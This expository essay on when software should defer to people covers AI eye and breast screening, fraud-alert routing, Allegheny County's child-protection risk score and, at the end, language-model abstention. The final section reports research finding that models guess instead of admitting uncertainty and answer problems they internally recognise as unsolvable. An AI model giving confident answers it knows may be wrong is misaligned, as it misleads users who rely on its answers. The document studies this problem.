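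Where patients already attend reliably, raising the software's sensitivity can bring more cases to care than improving attendance. Suppose 90% of flagged patients go to their appointment and the software has a sensitivity of 70.4%, as RetCAD did at its maker's threshold in Karlsburg. About 63% of cases then reach care. Perfect attendance would raise that to 70%, while the clinic's own lower threshold, which had a sensitivity of 93.6%, would raise it to 84% at 90% attendance. A programme therefore needs to know its attendance rate before deciding whether to spend money on better software or on getting people to the clinic.

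The two factors may also affect each other. People who travel a long way and learn that nothing is wrong may ignore the next referral or warn their neighbours, and the Thai nurses were already discouraging patients from joining the study. In the Tanzanian example with immediate results, lowering the threshold raises sensitivity by almost ten points, but a drop in attendance from 39% to 35% would cancel that gain.

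Higher attendance also gives specialists more work. At the higher threshold, an immediate result nearly doubles the number of people arriving at the clinic, from about 70 to 137 per 1,000 screened. Tanzania's health ministry, which collaborated on the trial, has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions. The researchers stressed that access to specialist care must also improve for screening to prevent more sight loss, according to 焦作网's *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

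## Software that decides how many people read a mammogram

Breast screening is probably the closest parallel to eye screening. A national programme takes breast X-rays (mammograms) of women who mostly feel well, and specialists look through thousands of normal ones to find the few that show disease. But a missed cancer can be fatal, and recalled women have more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. Cancer is also rarer than referable retinopathy. Swedish breast screening finds cancer in about five of every 1,000 women, whereas about 120 of every 1,000 encounters in the London eye study had referable retinopathy.

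European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which the second reader found only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so programmes have good reason to ask which mammograms need a second reader.

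### One reader or two

Lång's team ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists switched on the marks only after reading the mammogram unaided. Radiologists could send a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided whether to recall the woman.

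The software in MASAI never clears anyone by itself, so every woman's mammogram still needs at least one human reading. A radiologist can therefore find a cancer in a mammogram that scored 1, and early in the trial one did. Scotland's eye graders, by contrast, never see the patients whom iGradingM clears.

Human readers still decide which women to recall. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and the researchers told readers to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The readers recalled only 38.9% of them.

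### A cut-off set by workload

The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), describes a planned high-risk group of about 10% of women. Transpara was already calibrated to give each score to roughly a tenth of mammograms, so setting the cut-off at 10 fixed the amount of second reading in advance. Researchers also set one of the Scottish eye-screening thresholds by workload. The cut-off of 10 had clinical support too, because 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening in earlier studies of the same version of Transpara had scored 10.

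The researchers checked the trial's safety using results from 80,000 women, half of them in the software group. The next table gives that group's results by score. The last column roughly estimates how many second readings it takes to find one more cancer. It assumes that a second reader increases the number of cancers found by about 9% at every score, the average that the meta-analysis implies.

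| Risk score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Second readings per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 160 |
| 9 | 3,212 | 116 | 23 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 3,139 | 65 | 7 | 4,800 |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 54,000 |

Lång and colleagues assume 50 readings an hour. At that rate, finding one extra cancer takes about three hours of second reading among mammograms that score 10 and 30 hours among those that score 9. Programmes that give everyone two readers already spend about 45 hours per extra cancer. By that standard, mammograms that score 9 also warrant a second reader, and the cut-off of 10 makes most sense where there are too few radiologists to provide one.

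The table can also be used to estimate what Scotland's approach would do in breast screening. If the software had cleared everyone with a score of 7 or less, radiologists would have done about two-thirds less reading than they did in the software group. The programme would have missed at most six of the 244 cancers and avoided 253 false recalls. It would still have found at least 238 cancers, compared with 203 in the group with ordinary double reading. But some women are recalled because they report a lump, which is information the software doesn't have. Lång and colleagues also consider the legal position of software that reads alone uncertain.

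### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the new method or to ordinary double reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload, recalls and cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) adds the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings.

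| | Software chooses one or two readers | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software cut the number of readings by 44%, close to the largest cut possible if every woman's mammogram is still read at least once. If each consensus meeting counts as two readings, these meetings now take slightly more of radiologists' time than second readings do.

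The trial mainly tested whether the new method would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers weighed interval cancers against workload and decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. At the double-reading group's rate, a 20% increase would mean one extra interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved. The observed rate was 12% lower with the new method, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly met the limit. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of about 11 cancers could easily be chance.

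The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. The software group had 76 more of them, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, and finding them early could spare some women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Every extra cancer found raises sensitivity, whether or not it would have caused harm. It is reassuring that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the software group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. If the software mostly finds cancers earlier, the next round of screening should find fewer.

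The gain may also be smaller elsewhere, because the radiologists were mostly very experienced and worked at one hospital, in a programme that recalls only about 2% of women. At the safety check, radiologists had found 20% more cancers in the software group, and by the end, 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew as the radiologists learned to work with the software, but luck may have played a part.

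### A deferral rule learned from past cases

MASAI's cut-off takes no account of where radiologists tend to be right and the software wrong. Researchers at Google and DeepMind designed a system called CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to find those cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe how it works:

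1. Collect past cases with the software's score, the clinicians' decision and the true answer, usually from a biopsy.
2. Estimate how often clinicians were right at each score, separately for women with and without cancer. Cancers are few, so the method smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores.
3. Choose a weight λ, between 0 and 1, for sensitivity. Specificity gets the weight 1 − λ.
4. At each score, check whether the clinicians or the software would do better on that weighting, and defer wherever the clinicians would.

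Below the software's own cut-off for cancer, the software would clear the woman. Deferring then gains the cancers that clinicians catch, at the cost of the healthy women they recall. It is worthwhile when

λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians catch) > (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom clinicians recall)

Suppose a range of scores just below the cut-off contains 4% of all cancers and 3% of all healthy women. If clinicians catch half of those cancers and recall a tenth of those healthy women, deferring to them finds another 2% of all cancers and wrongly recalls 0.3% of all healthy women. If those two percentages are weighted equally, CoDoC defers. Above the cut-off, it defers if clinicians remove enough false alarms to outweigh the cancers they dismiss.

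Equal weights amount to using the Youden index, with the same implicit trade-off between misses and false recalls. The British test data had 61 women without cancer for each woman with it, so equal weights treat one miss as being as bad as 61 false recalls.

Chow's rule makes a system abstain when its confidence is low. CoDoC also accounts for whether someone else would do better, which is not always the case. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, the method improved three of five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis but not the two strongest. The researchers then fitted a far more flexible rule directly to the test cases, an unfair advantage, and even that barely helped those two.

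The main breast-screening test used the records of 25,856 British women screened between 2012 and 2015, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. This follow-up was longer than MASAI's, so the sensitivities are not comparable.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
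| CoDoC, set to reduce false recalls | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In the last row, human readings fall from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman and recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000. The paper's summary gives the drop in false positives as 25%, but these specificities imply about 20%. About two-thirds of women would have no human reader, a much bigger change than the one tested in MASAI.

These results are several years old, and they are reconstructions. No radiologist worked through a set of mammograms that CoDoC had selected, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the setting "hypothetical".

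Later prospective studies have tested simpler rules. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the software's result. A high score from the software sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that using software live as an additional reader found more cancers but raised workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The same study only modelled the use of software to reduce reading. One setting would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that double reading had found, while a more cautious setting would have cut it by 37% and missed none.

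### Readers change when their cases change

CoDoC's results assume that a radiologist would make the same decision about a mammogram whether the software deferred it or it came up in routine work. The method accounts for some mammograms being harder than others, since it measures clinicians' accuracy at each score, but it can't account for readers who behave differently once software selects their cases. The UK committee had the same worry about second graders in eye screening. Dvijotham and colleagues agree that the effect on readers needs prospective research.

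One experiment gives good reason to expect a change. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer was still present in only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, which could be due to chance. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

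The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. But *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* found the same pattern. Radiologists who read a set with many cancers had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the original screening readers. With software support, their sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28%, and they spent 13 seconds on each case instead of 21.

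Sorting mammograms by risk creates queues with very different cancer rates. At MASAI's safety check, readers had found cancer in one woman in 14 in the double-reading queue, compared with one in 1,000 in the single-reading queue. Readers may become more alert in the first queue and less alert in the second. If the deferred cases contain more cancer than usual, CoDoC's forecasts could therefore overestimate missed cancers and underestimate false recalls.

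Readers' accuracy can also depend on what they know about the software. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80 photographs that each person saw. People were right 58.4% of the time without a message and 61.9% of the time with a message saying the model had deferred. The researchers think the message may have made people concentrate harder.

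Showing people the model's prediction made them less accurate overall. The researchers had chosen photographs on which the model was right exactly half the time. When it was wrong and people saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. People also tended to struggle with the same photographs as the model, and handing over a difficult case achieves little if the person is guessing too. Without seeing the model's prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had judged correctly and on 50.5% of the others, about the same as guessing.

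Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts. Still, their finding seems to conflict with MASAI, where radiologists saw the software's score for every mammogram and did well. The likely reason is that the MASAI scores were more informative. The Serengeti model's predictions on the deferred photographs were no better than chance, while the 7% of women with a Transpara score of 10 had 85% of the cancers found. It may be wise to hide a prediction when a system defers a case because its confidence is low, and to show it when the system flags a case on good evidence.

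The MASAI researchers expected and wanted the scores to influence readers. They hoped a low score would discourage needless recalls and a high one would make readers look harder. Because they randomised women and counted what happened to them, the results already include the effect of any change in the readers' behaviour, good or bad. False recalls were almost the same in both groups, and interval cancers did not clearly increase.

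That answer is convincing for this software, this rule and these radiologists. It doesn't make forecasts from old records any safer, and the trial can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks or the second reader. Lång and colleagues also warn that proof of safety could itself lead radiologists to rely too much on the software over time.

### The four questions in breast screening

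Breast screening, like eye screening, needs capacity for two kinds of referral. A high score sends a mammogram to another radiologist, who spends a little over a minute reading it, and a recall sends the woman to a clinic for further tests. In MASAI, radiologists did about 48,000 fewer readings, which saved some 970 hours, while the clinic had 83 more women to see. As in the Scottish eye programme, software determined whose images got another look, but people still decided who went to the clinic.

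A missed cancer does more harm than most misses in eye screening. Swedish women return after 18 months or two years, about the same interval as for English eye patients on the longer recall, but a cancer can spread in that time. Interval cancers generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening. According to Lång and colleagues, 20% to 30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram when researchers rechecked it. Many of the referable cases that eye software misses need only closer monitoring, so Sweden has a better reason than Scotland to keep a human reader for everyone.

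A false recall is worse than an unnecessary eye appointment because it causes anxiety and sometimes leads to an invasive test. In MASAI, reading with AI support led to 2.3 false recalls for each cancer found, compared with 2.9 under double reading. An unnecessary second reading does the woman no harm, so a programme with enough radiologists could set a lower cut-off for second readings.

Breast programmes can learn their error rate better than eye programmes, which have only partial checks. Most dangerous cancers that screening misses eventually cause symptoms, and a cancer registry records them, so researchers can count misses among women the programme cleared. But this is slow. The MASAI trial enrolled its last woman in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026.

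Software can change faster than that. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers stayed at about 45%. A programme that installed the update and kept its cut-off at 10 would give second readers to a different group of women. Evans and colleagues suggest a faster check, in which known cases are regularly mixed into the ordinary queue. Unlike English eye graders, the readers would not know when they were being tested.

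## Fraud alerts and child-protection calls

In Sweden's breast-screening trial, the cut-off determined how much second reading radiologists did. At a bank's fraud desk, staffing determines the cut-off, because the analysts on shift can review only so many alerts and software has to settle the rest. In child protection, a false alarm can do more harm than in eye screening, because an unnecessary investigation can hurt the family it was meant to help, while an unnecessary eye appointment wastes a patient's morning.

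### The alert where review helps most

The German hospital with too few appointments did best by referring its riskiest patients. That rule can fail at a fraud desk, because software can reject a very suspicious application without help, and analysts make mistakes too. What matters is how much a review improves on the software's own decision:

gain from review = expected cost if the software decides − expected cost if the analyst decides

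Suppose three people apply for bank accounts and the only analyst has time to review one of them. Accepting a fraudster is 20 times as bad as rejecting an honest customer, so the software rejects anyone with more than a 4.8% chance of being a fraudster.

| | Application A | Application B | Application C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of fraud | 60% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Software's decision | Reject | Reject | Accept |
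| Expected cost of that decision | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Chance that the analyst spots a fraud of this kind | 95% | 98% | 50% |
| Chance that the analyst rejects an honest customer | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected cost if the analyst decides | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Gain from review | −0.24 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The analyst should review B, which lowers the expected cost of the three decisions from 2.15 to 1.53. A is the riskiest application, but reviewing it would raise the expected cost to 2.39, because the analyst would let 5% of such frauds through and the software would let none through. The software's decision is most costly on C, but the analyst is not much good at catching that kind of fraud.

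With several analysts, the desk also has to decide which analyst gets each alert. Suppose Ana would save 5 on the first alert and 4 on the second, Ben would save 4 on the first and 0 on the second, and each has time for one. Giving the first alert to Ana, who is better at it, leaves Ben with the second and saves 5 in total. Swapping them saves 8. So the desk has to assign the whole batch together, and do this for each shift, because spare time next week does not help with today's alerts.

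Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, built a method that does this, called DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework). Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe three parts. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. A second estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly, using past decisions. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past application, which is all a bank normally has. Both models give more weight in training to the costlier kind of error. A solver then chooses the assignments that maximise

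Σ P(i, j) × A(i, j)

P(i, j) is the estimated chance that decision-maker j gets alert i right, after the weighting for cost, and A(i, j) is 1 if j receives alert i and 0 otherwise. Each alert goes to exactly one decision-maker, either a person or the software, and no decision-maker exceeds its quota.

### Tests on simulated analysts

No public dataset records many fraud analysts judging the same applications, so Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) made one in *FiFAR*. They started with a million artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones and added 50 simulated analysts. A formula sets each analyst's probability of error based on the application and, for most analysts, the software's score. Some analysts rely heavily on the score, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older customers.

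They compared three ways of dividing the work under 300 combinations of quotas, absences and teams. The simplest rejected the riskiest 5% of applications automatically, gave the next riskiest to analysts at random until their quotas ran out, and accepted the rest. The other two predicted each analyst's errors, and one of them planned the assignments for a whole batch at once. Each method's score counts a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongful rejection as about 1/19.

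With a mixed team, random assignment did best, scoring between 746 and 768, where lower is better. The two methods that modelled the analysts scored between 765 and 790, and the software alone scored 918. Alves and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few frauds to learn which analysts miss which kinds. Planning assignments for whole batches beat random assignment when the team's errors were easier to predict, as with analysts who mostly copied the software.

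Extra reviewing capacity hardly mattered either. When analysts could review up to half of the applications instead of a fifth, the score under random assignment changed by less than 2%. Presumably so few applications that far down the ranking are fraudulent that reviewing them mainly creates chances to reject honest customers.

The later tests of DeCCaF used nine simulated analysts and only the applications that a first program had flagged. The analysts and the software each decided about a tenth of these alerts. The table gives the penalty for errors per 100 alerts, with one missed fraud counted as 1. The "older method" also predicts each analyst's accuracy, but it ignores quotas until an analyst's quota is full, then moves to the next best.

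| Honest applications flagged | Wrongful rejections as bad as one miss | Software alone | Random assignment | Older method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

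Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%. In the first row, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 test runs, no better than chance. When a miss was 88 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the model did worse than guessing at ranking which decisions the analysts would get right. DeCCaF still did well in the fourth row, perhaps because it could choose which alerts to leave to the software.

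These results show that the arithmetic works when analysts err in stable, predictable ways, but they are weak evidence about real fraud desks. The researchers built each simulated analyst to do better, on average, than rejecting every alert, so the tests could not have shown that human review was useless. The simulated analysts also don't get tired or change their habits when their cases change, as radiologists seem to.

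The method could also make good analysts look bad. Banks judge analysts on their error rates, and the best analyst's rate rises if they receive the hardest alerts. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some alerts at random. That would keep the comparison fair and provide fresh data on which alerts each analyst handles well, much as England's random recheck measures its graders.

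### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year from people worried about a child. Many concern a family's needs, such as housing, rather than abuse, according to the Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). The law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect. For the other calls, staff called screeners decide whether to investigate, and since August 2016 they have had a risk score to help them.

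The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates the score from county records, which include earlier calls about the family. It estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, and converts this to a number from 1 to 20. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes two defaults:

| Score | Children in the household | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | Investigate |
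| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or over | Do not investigate |
| Any other combination | | None |

Supervisors can override either default, and often do. Staff agreed with 61% of the defaults to investigate between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, which guards against anchoring.

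### What an investigation does to a family

*How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, by the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a visit in which a child welfare worker searches every room without a warrant, asks questions that imply bad parenting, and asks to see the children undressed, without the parent in the room, and to photograph them. Families go through this whether or not a child is in danger.

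The earlier cost rule treated harm as something that happens only when a referral is wrong. Here it is more natural to count a harm H for every family investigated and a benefit B for every child whom an investigation protects. If p is the chance that the child is in danger, an investigation is worthwhile when

p > H / B

If B is 20 and H is 1, the threshold is 5%. If an investigation is five times as harmful, the threshold rises to 25%. It also rises if investigations do less good. An eye clinic has treatments that work, so finding disease early usually helps the patient. A child protection agency may find a child in danger and have only foster care to offer, which carries its own risks, so B can be small even when the investigator is right about the danger.

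Needless interventions may also harm other children. Philadelphia City Council's *Special Committee on Child Separations in Philadelphia* (2022) argues that removing too many children overloads caseworkers and makes them less likely to find the few in real danger. In 2017 Philadelphia removed 8.5 children per 1,000, three times New York's rate, and the committee saw no evidence that its children were safer. Families differ between cities, so this comparison can't prove the committee's argument, but the mechanism is the same as in an overloaded eye clinic.

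### When the score was wrong

For a time, a fault in the county's software gave the tool wrong data, mostly because database queries returned zeros. Screeners sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low, and researchers could later calculate the correct ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool came into use.

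The tool changed which calls screeners investigated. They still investigated about 45% of calls, probably because the agency lacked the staff for more, so capacity was nearly as fixed as at a fraud desk. But among families who should have had the highest-risk label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. At that time, the label meant that a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

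Screeners were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Families who should have had the highest-risk label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families in the 11-to-15 group, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had recognized real risk.

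They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls displayed with the highest-risk label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, which was still above the average for all calls. Some of this is reasonable, since most of the errors were small and many mislabelled families would have scored fairly high anyway. But having to get a supervisor's approval made false alarms harder to correct than misses, even though false alarms hurt people in this setting.

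De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well because they had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Screeners trained since 2016 lack that last advantage, and there hasn't been a second fault to test them on. The MASAI radiologists and the Scottish eye graders mostly look at the same image as the software. The case for letting screeners overrule the software is much stronger because they have information it lacks.

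More recent evidence suggests that many scores have little influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool relied too much on a family's history and took no account of the context.

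### Race and disability

Before Allegheny County introduced the tool, its screeners investigated Black children at higher rates than White children with similar scores. The evidence mostly suggests that the tool narrowed this gap, although critics had feared that software trained on such decisions would widen it. In one study that Allegheny County DHS cites, the gap among the highest-risk calls fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. The county's review of three studies, including a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, reports that the overall gap in investigations fell by 32% to 50%. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) found signs that the gap in removals had disappeared.

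The county commissioned that last evaluation, and other policies changed at the same time. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who looked only at the first 17 months, found that the tool did not significantly change the disparities. They saw investigations fall slightly for Black children and rise slightly for White children. Narrowing the gap by investigating more White families makes treatment more equal, but it is an improvement only if those investigations protect children.

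A separate complaint concerns disability. The Hackneys, a couple from suburban Pittsburgh, lost custody of their baby daughter after she arrived at a hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. They and their lawyer believe the tool may have flagged them because of their disabilities, AP reported. ACLU researchers found that the tool could rate households with a disabled member as riskier than others, and that a different design could have reduced such effects with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The researchers asked the county and the tool's designers for comment but received none.

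Families and their lawyers complained to the US Justice Department, whose civil rights lawyers had encouraged some of the complaints, according to AP (2023). The department does not appear to have announced a finding. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as in use. Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties had similar systems by 2024, while Oregon had stopped using one over concerns about its effect on Black families.

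### Why accuracy is harder to know

Referring a patient doesn't change how the retina looks, but removal from home is a decision the agency and a court make, usually after an investigation. Suppose the county receives calls about 100 children in each of two neighbourhoods, and 20 in each are in danger. It investigates 80 children in the first and 20 in the second, chosen at random, and removes every child it finds in danger. The records will show 16 removals in the first neighbourhood and four in the second. Software trained on these records would rate children in the first as four times as risky, although the danger is the same. In reality the distortion is smaller, because a later call within the two years may lead the agency to a child it missed.

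Investigations also change the outcomes used to judge the score. If a worker finds a family in trouble and arranges treatment and housing, the child may stay safely at home, and a correct high score will count as a false alarm. Regular visits may also expose problems that would have gone unnoticed in another family, and the resulting removal will make the score look right. The usual statistics don't reveal either distortion.

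This weakens some of the figures on both sides. In a Californian comparison that the county cites, 74.9% of the children whom a similar model rated riskiest later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group chosen by a checklist. That shows the model is better than the checklist at predicting what agencies do, which is related to how much danger a child is in but doesn't measure it directly.

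Investigators don't see the score, so their results should be more independent, but the findings conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the share of investigations leading to a newly opened case rose from 18% to 21%. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), a later evaluation of a newer version of the tool, found that the share fell by eight percentage points. Cases opened after the compulsory investigations fell too, so something other than the tool probably caused at least part of the drop.

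England checks its eye graders by rereading a random tenth of the photographs they clear. Allegheny could do the equivalent by investigating a random tenth of the families whose calls it dismissed, but the investigations would harm those families. Hospital records offer a gentler check because they include children's injuries whether or not the county has investigated. The tool's developers compared its scores with such records in a 2020 paper, listed on the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. Injuries are an incomplete measure, since much neglect never puts a child in hospital. A randomised trial that counts injuries, as the one in Larimer County did, is a better check because it compares what happens to children with and without the tool.

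### The argument over the tool

The best argument for the tool, whatever its exact accuracy, is that someone has to choose which calls to investigate, and screeners can't absorb hundreds of pieces of data about each family while making more than 80 decisions a day between them. Before 2016 they investigated almost half of the calls that the tool scores as lowest-risk and dismissed one in four of those it scores as highest-risk. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, told LAist that a family's fate should not depend on which worker or supervisor takes the call. The tool can also draw attention to a child when the call sounds minor and the danger is visible only across many records.

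Consistency is worth less if the tool is consistently wrong about some families, which is the concern in the complaints about disability. Screeners interviewed by other researchers did not know what went into the score, and some felt pressure to follow it. In group discussions, parents, lawyers and social workers mostly disliked such tools. Some saw them as surveillance and wanted the county to give the money to families instead. The county replies that many of these fears are unjustified and that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That reply addresses the charge of racism better than the charge of surveillance, which would apply even if every score were accurate.

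The evidence is stronger for using the score to prompt a screener to look again than for making investigation the default. A prompt would still bring overlooked children to someone's attention, without requiring a supervisor to overturn a decision that no person had made. The county has also begun to move away from a choice between investigating and doing nothing. Its staff can offer services or other support without opening an investigation, and DHS says it is trying to reduce the use of involuntary services. If a call about bad housing proves unfounded, an offer of help does little damage, so the county can make that offer at a much lower level of risk than it would need to justify a search of the home.

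## When language models and agents should decline, refer or ask

Retinal software, mammogram software and Allegheny's risk score each answer one fixed question about every case. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accepts whatever its users type. When it can't answer reliably, it can reply "I don't know". A medical service built on a model can pass the patient to a doctor. An agent, a model that carries out tasks such as editing files or running commands, can ask its user before going on.

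A model that replies "I don't know" is abstaining, and often nobody else takes the case. Referring a patient to a doctor and asking a user are both deferrals, but the doctor has trained for the decision, while the user may just be the person who set the task.

### A penalty for guessing

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these persist partly because tests reward guessing. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

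Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that the researchers checked gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose models A and B both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. A declines the remaining 40, while B guesses and gets four of them right. B scores 64 to A's 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers.

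Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats "I don't know" when this is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), and cancelling the pt on each side leaves

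p > t

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is −0.2, and at 75% it is zero. The paper gives the penalty for this target as 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at 67%. Under this scoring A still has 60 points, but B drops to −44. Answering only when the chance of being right is above t is Chow's rule with the loss for abstaining set at 1 − t.

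The formula does not set the value of t. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the question, the use and the users. They accept arbitrary or even random targets, as long as the instructions state them. That is enough for a fair test, but not for ordinary use. A question about the maximum dose of a child's medicine needs a much higher target than one about a film's release date, and a worried parent is unlikely to specify a target.

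### Whether models act on their own doubts

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer outright. The questions have no known answer, leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, call for a subjective judgement or depend on outdated facts. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

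A model's confidence can guide abstention only if it matches accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The model must also use that confidence to decide whether to answer, which reasoning models can fail to do. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't abstain.

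Two papers from 2026 look at the same step. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models rate their confidence in their own multiple-choice answers using ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It reports causal evidence that models use this confidence to drive their behavior. The two papers' findings are compatible, because a model could answer less often when it is unsure and still answer far too often.

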